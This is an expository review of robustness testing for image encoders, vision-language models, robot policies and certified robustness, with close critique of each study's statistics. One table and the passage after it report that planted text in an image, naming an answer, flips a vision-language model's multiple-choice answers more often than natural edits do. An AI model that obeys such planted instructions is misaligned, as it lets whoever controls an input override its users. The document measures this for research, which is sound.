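Across the nine edits, the correlation between the average radius and the average accuracy drop was between 0.89 and 0.94. With only nine edits, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.9 is wide, from about 0.6 to 0.98. The radius can identify the harder edits, but not always the hardest one. For CLIP on ImageNet, the radius was largest under defocus blur, while accuracy fell most under glass blur.

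Frost ranks third on ImageNet for both classifiers but first on food, and it is by far the worst edit for depth. The radius partly reflects this variation, since frost also gave DINOv2 its largest radius on the indoor scenes. The unlabelled pictures should therefore come from the setting where the system will be used.

A small radius isn't always good. As an attempted remedy, the researchers trained CLIP further to give JPEG-compressed images the same embeddings as the originals. When this was the only goal, the average radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. The encoder had presumably learned to give every picture nearly the same embedding. Adding a second goal, to keep the embeddings of clean images unchanged, gave a radius of 0.06 with 68.0% accuracy.

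Interpreting a radius requires knowing how far apart the encoder places unrelated pictures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the six encoders are generally not robust, but they don't report this distance. Defocus blur gave an average radius of 0.108 for a CLIP model and 0.146 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. The larger radius could still be the less harmful one if DINOv2 places unrelated pictures farther apart.

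### When the answer stays the same

Wani and colleagues, whose flip rates for shifted and rescaled images appeared earlier, did make this comparison. They measured the distance between a vision-language model's internal states for an original image and its edited copy, then divided it by the average distance for unrelated images. The table lists this ratio as "drift". The table's flip rates are for multiple-choice questions from SEEDBench, answered by Qwen3-VL-2B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

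| Edit | Flip rate, Qwen 2B | Flip rate, Gemma 4B | Flip rate, Gemma 12B | Drift, Qwen 2B | Drift, Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 9.7% | 14.5% | 4.1% | 10% |
| Pad or crop, up to 16 pixels | 6.5% | 10.2% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 11% |
| Rescale to 90% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 11.3% | 4.8% | 8% |
| Rescale and pad | 8.0% | 11.4% | 17.8% | 5.7% | 13% |
| Rotate by 30° | 12.2% | 17.3% | 25.9% | 8.8% | 20% |
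| Text naming an answer | 19.2% | 20.3% | 31.6% | 77.7% | 18% |

Adding text that names an answer flips the most answers, but that text is a planted instruction, not a natural edit. Rotation is the most disruptive natural edit for all three models. It also lowers Qwen's accuracy by 1.8 points, while the other geometric edits lower it by 0.7 or less. However, a 30° rotation is a much bigger change than a 16-pixel shift, so the ranking might differ with a 5° rotation.

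Rotation can also change the correct answer to a question about what is above or beside something, so Wani and colleagues tested 100 images with edits that can't move objects. Gaussian blur flipped 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%. The model is therefore unstable under other edits too, but these results don't show how many of the flips under rotation occurred because the correct answer had changed.

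With the planted text, Qwen's internal state moved 77.7% as far as it would for an unrelated picture, yet about four in five answers stayed the same. The cases where the answer changed can't account for all of this movement. Even if the internal state in those cases had moved twice the distance between unrelated pictures, it would still have moved about half that distance on average in the other cases.

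This is weaker evidence about natural edits than it may seem. The drift was measured while the model wrote an answer in its own words, so some of it may reflect different wording. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on states recorded before the answer begins. There, the planted text also caused the most drift in Qwen, but only 18% in Gemma 4B. The natural edits in the table moved Qwen's state by at most 9% and Gemma 4B's by at most 20%.

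Ranking these edits by answer flip rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by drift. The two orders are identical for Qwen, and only the last two rows swap places for Gemma 4B. Like drift, flip rate can be measured without labels.

Answers alone give less warning of a failure that is close. Suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.10 on a clear image, and 0.55 and 0.45 in light fog. The answer hasn't changed, but slightly denser fog might flip it. Wani and colleagues measure this lead as a margin,

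Margin = log p(preferred option) − log p(runner-up)

which here falls from 2.2 to 0.2. A tester who records margins can find such cases without access to the model's internal states.

### Questions that barely depend on the picture

The model can answer many test questions from the text or from a detail that survives any corruption, so its accuracy on those questions doesn't measure damage to the image. If a fifth of the questions depend on what blur removes, and accuracy on those falls by 10 points, overall accuracy drops by only 2 points.

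Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, built a benchmark, Bench-C, from the questions that do respond. They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and applied 19 corruptions at five severities each. Three small models answered every version. For each question, corruption and model, they computed

Inconsistency = (1 − λ) / (1 − 1/K)

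where K is the number of options and λ is the sum of squared answer shares that Zhong and colleagues used to flag weak images, here taken over the model's answers at the five severities. With four options, the answers A, A, A, B, B give (1 − 0.52) / 0.75 = 0.64, and five identical answers give 0. Most questions scored near zero. The researchers discarded those with an average of exactly zero and favoured the rest by inconsistency and variety of content, which left 849.

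The formula leaves out the answer to the clean image. A model that answers A on the clean image and B at all five severities gets a score of 0, although even the mildest corruption changed its answer. A question would be discarded for this reason only if the pattern held for every corruption and all three models, so this probably affects few questions. Including the clean answer would still be an easy improvement.

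Blur and elastic distortion did the most damage to the 13 larger models that Sui and colleagues tested on Bench-C. Noise was also harmful at high severity, while brightness and fog were comparatively mild. Blur may have ranked at the top partly because web pages, maps and charts are among the benchmark's largest categories, and questions about them often depend on small print. Bench-C is a stress test, so its drops of 4.0 to 11.5 points don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

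The more accurate models tended to lose more accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest drop, 11.5 points, while Emu3-Chat started at 35.2% and lost 4.1 points. Sui and colleagues see the larger drops as a sign of greater fragility, but Emu3-Chat had less accuracy to lose. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and Emu3-Chat would have lost 40% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 28% for Qwen2.5-VL.

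They also score the probabilities behind each answer. If p is the probability of the chosen option, the error is 1 − p for a correct answer and p for a wrong one. Their robustness score falls when corruption raises this error, with an extra penalty if the model also becomes more certain. Some mild corruptions slightly improved accuracy, but the score fell in every such case. Idefics3, for example, went from 56.0% to 56.7% under mild spatter, a gain of about six questions, which could easily be luck.

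A model loses points for being less sure of a correct answer in a badly blurred picture, even though more doubt may be appropriate there. The score also ranks the 13 models in nearly the same order as the accuracy drop does, with no model moving more than two places.

When a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times with random sampling and counting the answers. In a small test with Qwen3-VL-Plus, Sui and colleagues got almost the same robustness score this way as from the true probabilities (−0.036 against −0.037).

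### Are larger models more robust?

Gemma 12B is more accurate than Gemma 4B on SEEDBench (53% against 47%), but every edit in the earlier table flips more of its answers. At least one edit flips the answer on 67% of images for the 12B model and 47% for the 4B model. For Qwen3-VL, the share is 38% at 2B, 48% at 4B and 40% at 8B, so it does not rise or fall steadily with size. Wani and colleagues also tested a 32B version of Qwen3-VL, but its accuracy was only 44%, which they attribute to the way they score options.

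The LLaVA-OneVision family shows why a low flip rate can mislead. The 0.5B model's answer flips on 20% of images, compared with 26% for the 7B model, but the smaller model is right only 33% of the time. A model whose answers depend little on the image will give stable answers even when the image is badly distorted.

Saxena and colleagues counted how many of their 133 settings lowered a model's MMBench accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value. For Qwen3-VL the share was 3.8% at 4B, 5.3% at 8B and 3.8% at 30B. For InternVL3.5 it was 9.8% at 4B, 8.3% at 8B and 9.0% at 14B. Model family mattered more than size, and families also differed in how sensitive they were to particular perturbations. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points and Qwen's by 5.1, while strong pixelation lowered InternVL's by 13.0 and Qwen's by 6.1.

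For encoders, the effect of model size depends on the family. Larger CLIP models generally had a larger divergence radius, but the larger DINOv2 model had a smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest the difference comes from training, since CLIP learns from images with captions and DINOv2 from images alone. They report accuracy drops for only one model in each family, so it isn't certain that the larger CLIP models lose more accuracy.

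### Looking at part of the picture first

Some vision-language models draw a box around the part of the image that matters for the question, crop it, and answer using both the crop and the full image. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, ran two models with and without the cropping step on questions about birds, receipts, documents and everyday photographs containing text. GPT-4o judged the free-form answers.

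They report an average relative drop, the accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy, of 26.3% with cropping and 18.6% without. Four of their 12 perturbations are adversarial attacks, however. Averaging their published accuracies over the eight natural edits gives the following drops in percentage points:

| Edit | Without cropping | With cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 3.3 | 13.5 |
| Zoom blur | 5.1 | 11.7 |
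| Elastic distortion | −0.6 | 9.5 |
| Defocus blur | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Impulse noise | −0.7 | 5.8 |
| Shot noise | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Pixelation | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Average | 1.6 | 7.9 |

Cropping raises accuracy from 34% to 50% on clean images and from 32% to 42% on edited ones. It is usually still worth using, but its advantage shrinks from about 16 points on clean images to about 9 on edited ones. Cropping also turns elastic distortion from a harmless edit into one of the hardest.

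The exact ranking is uncertain. The bird accuracies all move in steps of two points, as they would with only 50 images. The paper also gives two conflicting results for zoom blur on receipts, and using the other one would make it the hardest edit with cropping, at 15.1 points. Without cropping, the models read only about 10% of the receipts correctly, so their accuracy again could not fall much.

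Xu and colleagues trace the extra losses to the crop. When an edit made the model's box overlap less with the correct region, its final answers also got worse. Adding crops from a separate object detector, Grounding DINO, raised accuracy on perturbed images by about 6% on average. The extra crops might help just as much on clean images, so this gain alone doesn't show that the model became less sensitive.

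### Why the studies disagree about the hardest edit

| Study | Task and answer format | Hardest natural edits | Mildest edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Naming objects and food; estimating depth | Glass blur, defocus blur, frost | Contrast, brightness |
| Wani and colleagues | Multiple choice on varied scenes | Rotation | Small shifts |
| Sui and colleagues | Multiple choice, selected questions | Blur, elastic distortion | Brightness, fog |
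| Xu and colleagues, with cropping | Free-form answers, mostly about text in images | Contrast, zoom blur | Pixelation |
| Saxena and colleagues | Multiple choice on varied scenes (MMBench) | Upsampling, elastic distortion, zoom blur | Automatic contrast adjustment |

Contrast is the mildest edit in one study and the hardest in another, mainly because the severity ranges differ. Liu and colleagues never reduce contrast below 30% of the original. Xu and colleagues go lower at three of their five levels, down to 5%, where the picture is almost uniform grey. Likewise, the strongest Gaussian noise in the encoder study has a standard deviation of 0.10, while the ImageNet-C levels run from 0.08 to 0.38. CLIP's 2.4-point drop under noise therefore doesn't show that its drop would also be small with a very noisy camera.

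Sensitivity also depends on the task. Saxena and colleagues found that inverting colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, where the image contributes much less. Some of the larger drop may be legitimate, because a question about an object's colour has a different answer after inversion.

The answer format can also change which edits are most disruptive. Wani and colleagues also used POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present and accepts only yes or no. Rotation disrupted the model more on this test than even the planted text did, perhaps because an instruction to choose option B has little effect when there are no lettered options. Rotation mostly made the model miss objects that were present. Some edits also removed false detections, so a tester should count misses and false detections separately.

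Finally, each study can rank only the edits it tests. Three of the five studies don't test rotation, and only Saxena and colleagues test upsampling, a form of resizing. At its strongest, upsampling removed 66% of the image's contribution on MMBench.

Brightness changes are among the easiest perturbations in almost every study, as they were for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and some form of blur is among the hardest in most of them. An engineer with time for only a few tests could reasonably start with blur and with the resizing steps in the system's own software, which affect every image the model receives.

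## Robot policies: ranking scene changes and collecting data for the worst

A robot acts on what it sees, so a change can make it fail even when its model still recognises the objects. If the camera tilts by a few degrees, the model may recognise a drinks can but estimate its position three centimetres too far to the left, so the gripper misses it.

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually an instruction and the arm's position, into movements. Many movements can be acceptable, so testers measure the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task.

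Each attempt involves many decisions, and small errors add up. If each of T decisions has a probability p of ruining the attempt, independently of the others, then

Success rate = (1 − p)ᵀ

With 30 decisions, an error rate of 1% per decision gives a success rate of 74%, and an error rate of 3% gives 40%. A new background that adds only two points to the error rate would lower the success rate by 34 points. This calculation assumes that decisions are independent, which real ones aren't. The robot gets a new image after each movement and can correct a small mistake, but a mistake can also move the arm somewhere that no training example covered, where the next decision is more likely to be wrong.

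This also weakens the matched design of a sweep, because the tester can fix the starting scene but not the later images, which depend on how the robot moves.

### Five scene changes on a real robot

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested a mobile robot that picks up a named object, such as a water bottle, from a cabinet top. Its policy had learned by imitating more than 115,000 human-guided demonstrations. The researchers changed one feature of the scene at a time:

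| Change | New versions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| Other objects on the table | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% |
| Camera direction | 2 | 45.8% |

The paper describes 12 trials per factor, but 12 trials can't produce a rate of 45.8% or 88.9%. The percentages fit 12 trials for each new version of a factor, which makes 24 to 36 trials per factor. With so few trials, the 7-point gap between camera direction and table texture could easily be chance, as could the order of the three mildest changes. The 43-point gap between camera and background is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The whole study, including comparisons of training methods, took 1,440 trials, so making the ranking much more precise would have taken a lot more work.

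When the researchers covered the clear wall between the robot's table and the office beyond with patterned paper, the robot's success rate fell by 3 points. When they covered the table with the same paper, it fell by 39 points, so the effect of a new texture depends greatly on its location.

The ranking also reflects what the training data lacked. All the demonstrations used one camera direction, but they included many backgrounds because about two thirds came from other settings and tasks, such as opening a fridge. Xie and colleagues controlled the variety of training scenes in a simulator and found that new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or extra objects. Camera position was still among the hardest changes, but raising the number of training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest loss from about 40 points to less than 10.

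### Seven factors and ten models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which build on large models already trained on images and text. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of these models on variations of 40 simulated household tasks. Their first sweep appears to have used 14,000 altered tasks, or 2,000 per factor. Averaging their published results over the ten models gives this profile, against a success rate of 90.6% on the original tasks:

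| Factor | Mean success | Mean drop (points) | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position and direction | 28.5% | 62.1 | 19.1, 90.9 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 30.5% | 60.1 | 44.9, 87.6 |
| Blur and fog in the image | 50.8% | 39.8 | 9.7, 70.3 |
| Layout of objects | 60.9% | 29.7 | 15.2, 60.9 |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 29.6 | 6.0, 72.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 25.3 | 14.0, 49.7 |
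| Background and surface textures | 67.5% | 23.1 | 2.8, 64.6 |

Background, lighting and camera rank in the same order as on the real robot. But the averages hide large differences between models. Camera changes were hardest for five models, and changes to the arm's starting pose were hardest for the other five. Half of the ten models belong to one family, OpenVLA and its descendants, so the averages disproportionately reflect that family's weaknesses.

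Some of the camera changes double the camera's distance from the scene or move it up to 75 degrees around the scene, although the abstract calls the perturbations modest. A bolted-down camera would shift much less if someone knocked it. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, the loss roughly doubled as they widened the range of camera positions from 2.5 to 7.5 centimetres in either direction, so an engineer should test the movement that the actual mount allows.

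A second camera helps a great deal when the first is altered. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera as well as an external one, succeeded in 59.7% of tasks with an altered external camera, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. The perturbation did not alter the wrist camera, so the gap shows the value of a second view rather than greater tolerance of a moved camera. Under new lighting the rates were 85.8% and 68.2%, and under new backgrounds they were almost identical.

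The small loss from rewording instructions is also misleading because OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored the instructions. It did about as well on one group of tasks when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, but its success rate fell almost to zero when they changed the requested object. Told to pick up the butter, for example, the robot still picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task. Testers can check for this by adding a change that should alter the robot's behaviour and seeing whether it does.

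For the final benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed the tasks that all or most of the models could do, which left 10,030. They sorted these into five difficulty levels by how many of four chosen models succeeded, from level 1, which all four solved, to level 5, which none did. The average success of those four models therefore falls from 100% to 0% by definition, so the resulting plot isn't a severity curve. To show where a policy starts to fail, a severity curve has to use a property of the scene, such as the camera's angle in degrees.

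### What changed in 2026

By October 2026, the arm's starting pose had gone from one of the hardest factors to one of the easiest, at least for one model. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop as well as what to do. The model succeeded in 96.2% of the *LIBERO-Plus* tasks with a new starting pose, compared with 46.2% for the best of the ten earlier models. It had trained only on the original demonstrations, so the improvement didn't require data on new starting poses. It reached 94.1% with new backgrounds and 87.8% overall, but changes of viewpoint remain a weakness.

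The same remedy can also help with different factors in different models. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a new training method, JAM, with two base models on 1,506 of the benchmark's tasks. With the base model Ovis-U1, the JAM policy succeeded on 71 camera tasks that the ordinary policy failed, and the ordinary policy succeeded on 9 that the JAM policy failed, a clear improvement. With Wan, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference, and the largest gain was for the arm's starting pose. An engineer who changes the base model therefore needs a new profile, even if the training method stays the same.

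### Predicting the profile from edited photographs

Simulators make large sweeps affordable, but building an accurate one for a new workplace can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to predict a real robot's profile without a simulator and without running the robot in the altered conditions. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. An image generator, Imagen 3, edits photographs that the robot took at the start of ordinary attempts. It might add a person near the table or turn the table blue.
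2. A vision-language model picks the best of four edits, or rejects them all if none shows the requested change.
3. The policy's own network converts each edited image into an embedding. RoboART computes d(x), the average cosine distance from this embedding to those of the k most similar ordinary images.
4. It flags the image as unusual if d(x) exceeds a threshold τ, and predicts

Success rate = 1 − share of edited images with d(x) > τ

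The robot succeeded in about 65% of attempts under ordinary conditions, so the researchers set the threshold τ to flag about 35% of ordinary images. If 90 of 100 images edited to show a raised table exceed τ, the predicted success rate is 10%. Unusual images may not lead to failure at this rate, or at all, so the method needed a physical test.

Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies for grasping objects, one of which combines a learned policy with a conventional motion planner. They ran each at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions, for more than 500 trials. The conditions were three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person standing close to the table, and a change of table height. Changing the table height did far more harm than one might expect, cutting the success rate of the policy with the motion planner from about 65% to 10%. RoboART predicted both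 this drop and the small effect of a person standing nearby.

| Policy | Rank correlation between predicted and measured success | Average error of predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with motion planner | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Learned policy alone | 0.7 | 19 points |

With only twelve conditions, a rank correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The paper attributes errors of roughly this size to noise in the measured success rates. With twenty trials, that noise alone would cause an average error of up to 9 points, which accounts for most of the first policy's error but only about half of the second's. The two policies also used different values of k and different numbers of ordinary images. If the researchers chose these settings after seeing the trial results, the predictions for a new policy could be worse.

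The researchers make the table-height images by zooming in on the part of the image that shows the table. Their prompt for this condition also changes the colour of the table mat. Unless the physical trials changed it too, some of the predicted loss may come from the colour change.

RoboART uses only the first image of each attempt, so it can't detect errors that build up as the arm moves. It also can't predict the effect of changes that aren't visible to the camera, such as a heavier object. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and note that the edited lighting doesn't move the shadows as real light would. A rough ranking is still useful if it shows which few conditions to set up first.

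### Collecting data for the worst conditions

For the policy with the motion planner, the three conditions with the worst predicted performance were blue light, a different table height and a blue table. Majumdar and colleagues spent about an hour collecting roughly 100 demonstrations in each condition, then trained the policy further on a mix of 80% old and 20% new data. Success in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under other light and table colours for which they had collected no data.

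A sevenfold rise is possible only from a success rate of 14% or less, so these ratios partly reflect how poor the policy was at first. The gains are still large, but the experiment doesn't show how much the predictions contributed to them, because it didn't include a second policy trained with 300 new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. Success in ordinary conditions also rose, which suggests that some of the benefit came from extra training or from more varied data of any kind.

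*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compares targeted and uniform data collection for a robot that navigates indoors. Its method groups past failures by cause, such as featureless walls and thin objects. Adding 40,000 training samples from places with these features cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while adding the same number of uniformly collected samples cut it to 34%. However, the targets came from observed failures rather than from a sweep.

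*Mulligan* (2026) gives a likely reason for such a difference. Its robot policy was nearly perfect from most starting arrangements, and almost all the failures came from a small region, even though the training data covered the arrangements evenly. With uniform collection, the operator would have spent most of their time on cases the robot could already handle.

Predicted failures may be less useful than observed ones for choosing where to collect demonstrations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fitted a statistical model to a limited number of robot trials and used it to predict failures in untested combinations of conditions. In both experiments, new demonstrations at the predicted failures improved the robot, but demonstrations at failures seen during testing improved it more. A sensible procedure would be to use image edits to choose the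 conditions for physical trials, then collect demonstrations only where the robot fails in those trials.

### Choosing augmentations from a ranking

With still images, software can alter the training pictures, so researchers don't need to collect new demonstrations. Chaurakoti and Kar (2026), in *Perturbation-Aware Diffusion-Guided Hybrid Segmentation for Robust and Annotation-Efficient Plant Stress Phenotyping*, used a sweep to choose their alterations. Their model marks the diseased areas in photographs of crops. They score it out of 100 by dividing the area where the prediction and the correct marking overlap by the total area that either covers, then averaging over classes.

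They ranked the perturbations by the loss in this score and gave the worst ones the highest priority in retraining. The first phase of retraining used mild changes, and the second added stronger ones such as haze, shadow and partial occlusion. These are the results for the seven most harmful perturbations:

| Condition | Score before | Score after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
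| Clean | 70.7 | 71.7 | – | – |
| Greyscale | 44.8 | 63.8 | 25.9 | 7.9 |
| Fog | 62.5 | 71.5 | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| Missing patches | 64.8 | 68.3 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Shadow | 67.4 | 71.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Noise | 68.2 | 69.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Blur | 68.6 | 70.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Change of perspective | 69.1 | 70.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Each loss is measured against the same model's clean score, so it excludes the one-point gain that retraining brought on clean images. Retraining almost eliminated the loss in fog but did not reduce the loss from changes of perspective.

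Chaurakoti and Kar compare the retrained model only with the original, so they can't isolate the benefit of the ranking. A standard set of augmentations might have worked just as well, since fog, noise, blur and shadow are common choices. To find out, they would need to retrain the same starting model for the same length of time with all the augmentations at equal priority, and again with the priorities shuffled. Retraining it without any augmentations would show the effect of the extra training alone.

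Their priorities don't follow the ranking exactly either. Motion blur, low contrast and darkening each caused a drop of between 0.8 and 1.2 points and received low priority, while vertical flips caused a drop of only 0.5 points and received medium priority.

Ranking conditions by loss alone may also misdirect training. Greyscale causes by far the largest loss, but a farmer's colour camera will seldom produce a greyscale image, and discoloration is often a symptom of disease. Training a model to do without colour could waste effort better spent on fog or shadow. Multiplying each loss by how often the condition occurs would avoid this.

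### Does training help most where the loss is largest?

Zhang, Pan and colleagues looked for such a pattern in four language models in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021). They applied eight changes to text, such as typing errors, shuffled words and look-alike letters. For each change, they measured the loss of accuracy, the gain from adding altered text to the training data, and how easily the model could learn to detect the change. Changes that a model learned to detect easily tended to harm it more (rank correlations between detectability and robustness were −0.64 to −0.82 on three datasets). Training on those changes also tended to help more (correlations of 0.75 to 0.85). They conclude that augmentation works better against the changes a model is more sensitive to.

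Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If one change lowers performance by 20 points, another lowers it by 2, and training removes both losses, the gains are 20 and 2. Zhang and colleagues argue that room for improvement is not the whole explanation, because how detectable a change is could affect both the loss and the gain. That is plausible, but the correlations would look much the same if training removed a similar share of every loss.

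Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, come closer to separating the two explanations in vision. They adjusted six natural perturbations until each lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 10 points, then trained on each in turn. Training recovered all the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not on every other dataset. If only the size of the initial loss mattered, the gains should have been equal, but training on elastic distortion, wave-like distortion or occlusion gave better results than training on noise, blur or changes in colour saturation.

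The retraining experiment in *LIBERO-Plus* allows a similar check for robots. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded movements in altered simulated scenes and kept the successful attempts, more than 20,000 in all. They collected 4,000 recordings for each factor, except that layout received 2,400 and the arm's starting pose none. The table compares the retrained model with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained only on the original tasks:

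| Factor | Success before | Success after | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pose (no new data) | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Blur and fog | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |

The same number of recordings added 37 points for camera changes and only 3 for backgrounds, so the points gained agree with the language result. The share of failures removed is much less regular, and was higher for blur and fog than for layout, although layout started with more failures. The camera result may also be too favourable, because the training viewpoints were only 5 degrees from the test viewpoints.

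For planning, the number of failures removed matters more than the share, so the largest losses are a reasonable place to start. But a ranking doesn't show how much effort or expense each remedy will take. The arm's starting pose was the worst factor for this model and the only one for which no new data was collected, probably because recorded movements don't work from a different starting point and someone would have had to guide the robot again. For the camera, a sturdier mount might be cheaper than collecting more data. After retraining, the tester should repeat the whole sweep, because training that improves one condition can worsen another. Training on noise, for example, worsened performance in fog.

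## Certified robustness along single directions

A sweep leaves the severities between the tested ones unchecked. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of a search through a million rotation angles between 0° and 90°. Even if the model is right at 30° and at 30.00009°, it could be wrong at some angle in between. A certificate rules this out by proving that, for a given image, no severity up to some bound changes the model's answer.

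Each image has a true threshold, the smallest severity that changes the answer. If a sweep finds a failure at 12°, the threshold is at most 12°. If a proof covers every angle up to 8°, it is at least 8°. In general,

certified range ≤ true threshold ≤ smallest failure found

### Why pixel guarantees say little about brightness

The most common certificates cover every way of changing each pixel by up to ε. For the two-pixel classifier, with weights of 3 and −3 and a score of 1.2, the worst such change is a loss of contrast, and the certified bound is

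ε = 1.2 / (3 + 3) = 0.2

The answer stays the same under any brightness change smaller than 0.7. A verifier that treats the pixels as independent can certify changes only up to 0.2, because its ranges for larger changes include images that no brightness setting produces, in which the right pixel is the brighter one.

Semantify-NN, the method that Mohapatra and colleagues propose, keeps the pixels tied together. It places an extra layer in front of the network that takes a setting, such as a brightness b and a contrast c, and computes the pixels from it:

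g(x, b, c) = min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1)

Ordinary networks already contain operations like this min and max, so an existing verifier can treat the layer and the network as one larger network whose only inputs are b and c. The verifier encloses every curved or kinked step between two straight lines, then uses these lines to compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead over a wrong one. A positive bound proves that the correct class stays ahead of that wrong class throughout the range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because either the model fails somewhere in the range or the lines are too far apart. In the two-pixel example, this method certifies the full 0.7.

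Splitting the range into pieces and proving each one separately brings the lines closer together. For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units, treating the pixels as independent certified an average lightness change of about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra layer raised this to 0.059, and splitting raised it to 0.261. A grid search found the first failure at 0.276 on average, so a better proof could add at most about 0.015.

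| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 network, certified | CIFAR-10 network, first failure found | Traffic-sign network, certified | Traffic-sign network, first failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees on the colour wheel) | 67° | 87° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.325 | 0.346 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Rotation | 14.8° | 37.5° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

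These are the average ranges, over 200 images, in which the model can't switch to one randomly chosen wrong class. The range in which it can't switch to any wrong class may be shorter. Mohapatra and colleagues also plot the certified range for brightness when contrast varies by up to 1%, 3% or 5%.

Whole-pixel shifts and square occlusion patches don't need the extra layer. A small image has a limited number of them, so testing them all proves the result. On CIFAR-10 this took about a second per image, and a small convolutional network had an average range of 4.5 pixels for shifts.

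### Why rotation is hard to certify

As an image rotates, each pixel's value rises and falls sharply, and a pair of straight lines fits that curve badly. Without splitting the range of angles, the verifier certified the CIFAR-10 network for only 0.006° of rotation, compared with 14.8° for the same network after splitting. Plain splitting would have needed around 40,000 pieces, so Mohapatra and colleagues worked in steps of half a degree and divided each step into 100 parts that share most of the computation.

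They also prove that a single pass can fail even on a perfect classifier. If one pass certifies two images, it also certifies every blend of them. The average of two differently rotated 3s can look like an 8, and a perfect classifier would label it an 8, so no single pass can certify both rotations.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, attribute much of the looseness to bounding each operation in a rotation separately, from the sine and cosine to the interpolation between pixels. Their method, Super-DeepG, builds on an earlier one called DeepG and treats a pixel's whole path as one curve:

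1. It computes the pixel's value at several sample angles and fits a straight line below these points, as close to them as possible.
2. It works out the fastest rate at which the gap between the curve and the line can change.
3. It lowers the line far enough that the curve can't dip below it between samples. The same procedure gives a line above the curve.

Suppose the gap is 0.10 at a sample angle and can change by at most 2 per degree. Within 0.04° of that angle the gap can't fall below 0.02, so the line is safe there. At 0.1° it could reach −0.10, so the method would have to lower the line or sample more densely. An ordinary sweep lacks this limit on the rate of change. Cohen and colleagues made DeepG up to 526 times faster by replacing its step-by-step optimisation with formulas that run in parallel on a graphics processor.

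### When a loose proof changes the ranking

The traffic-sign network in the table has a certified rotation range about twice as large as the CIFAR-10 network's, but the CIFAR-10 network's first failure was found at a slightly larger average angle. The traffic-sign network's true average tolerance is between 31.5° and 33.4°, while the CIFAR-10 network's could be anywhere from 14.8° to 37.5°, so we can't tell from these data which is more robust to rotation. The traffic-sign network clearly tolerates more hue change, since the two networks' intervals for hue don't overlap.

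A similar reversal occurs on handwritten digits. A network trained against small pixel attacks has a certified range of 45.5° and first fails at 46.0°, while the convolutional network LeNet has a certified range of 43.3° and first fails at 48.0°. Ranking the networks by certified range alone would put the attack-trained network first, perhaps only because its proof is tighter.

The certified range also depends on how the verifier splits the perturbation range into pieces. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, compared splitting methods for brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. With a limit of 90 minutes, splitting the range into equal pieces certified an average of 73% of the largest certifiable range. Their own method, VeeP, chooses the size of each piece based on the success and speed of earlier ones, and certified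 at least 96%. If one team certifies brightness with VeeP and another certifies hue with equal pieces, part of the difference between their results will come from the splitting method.

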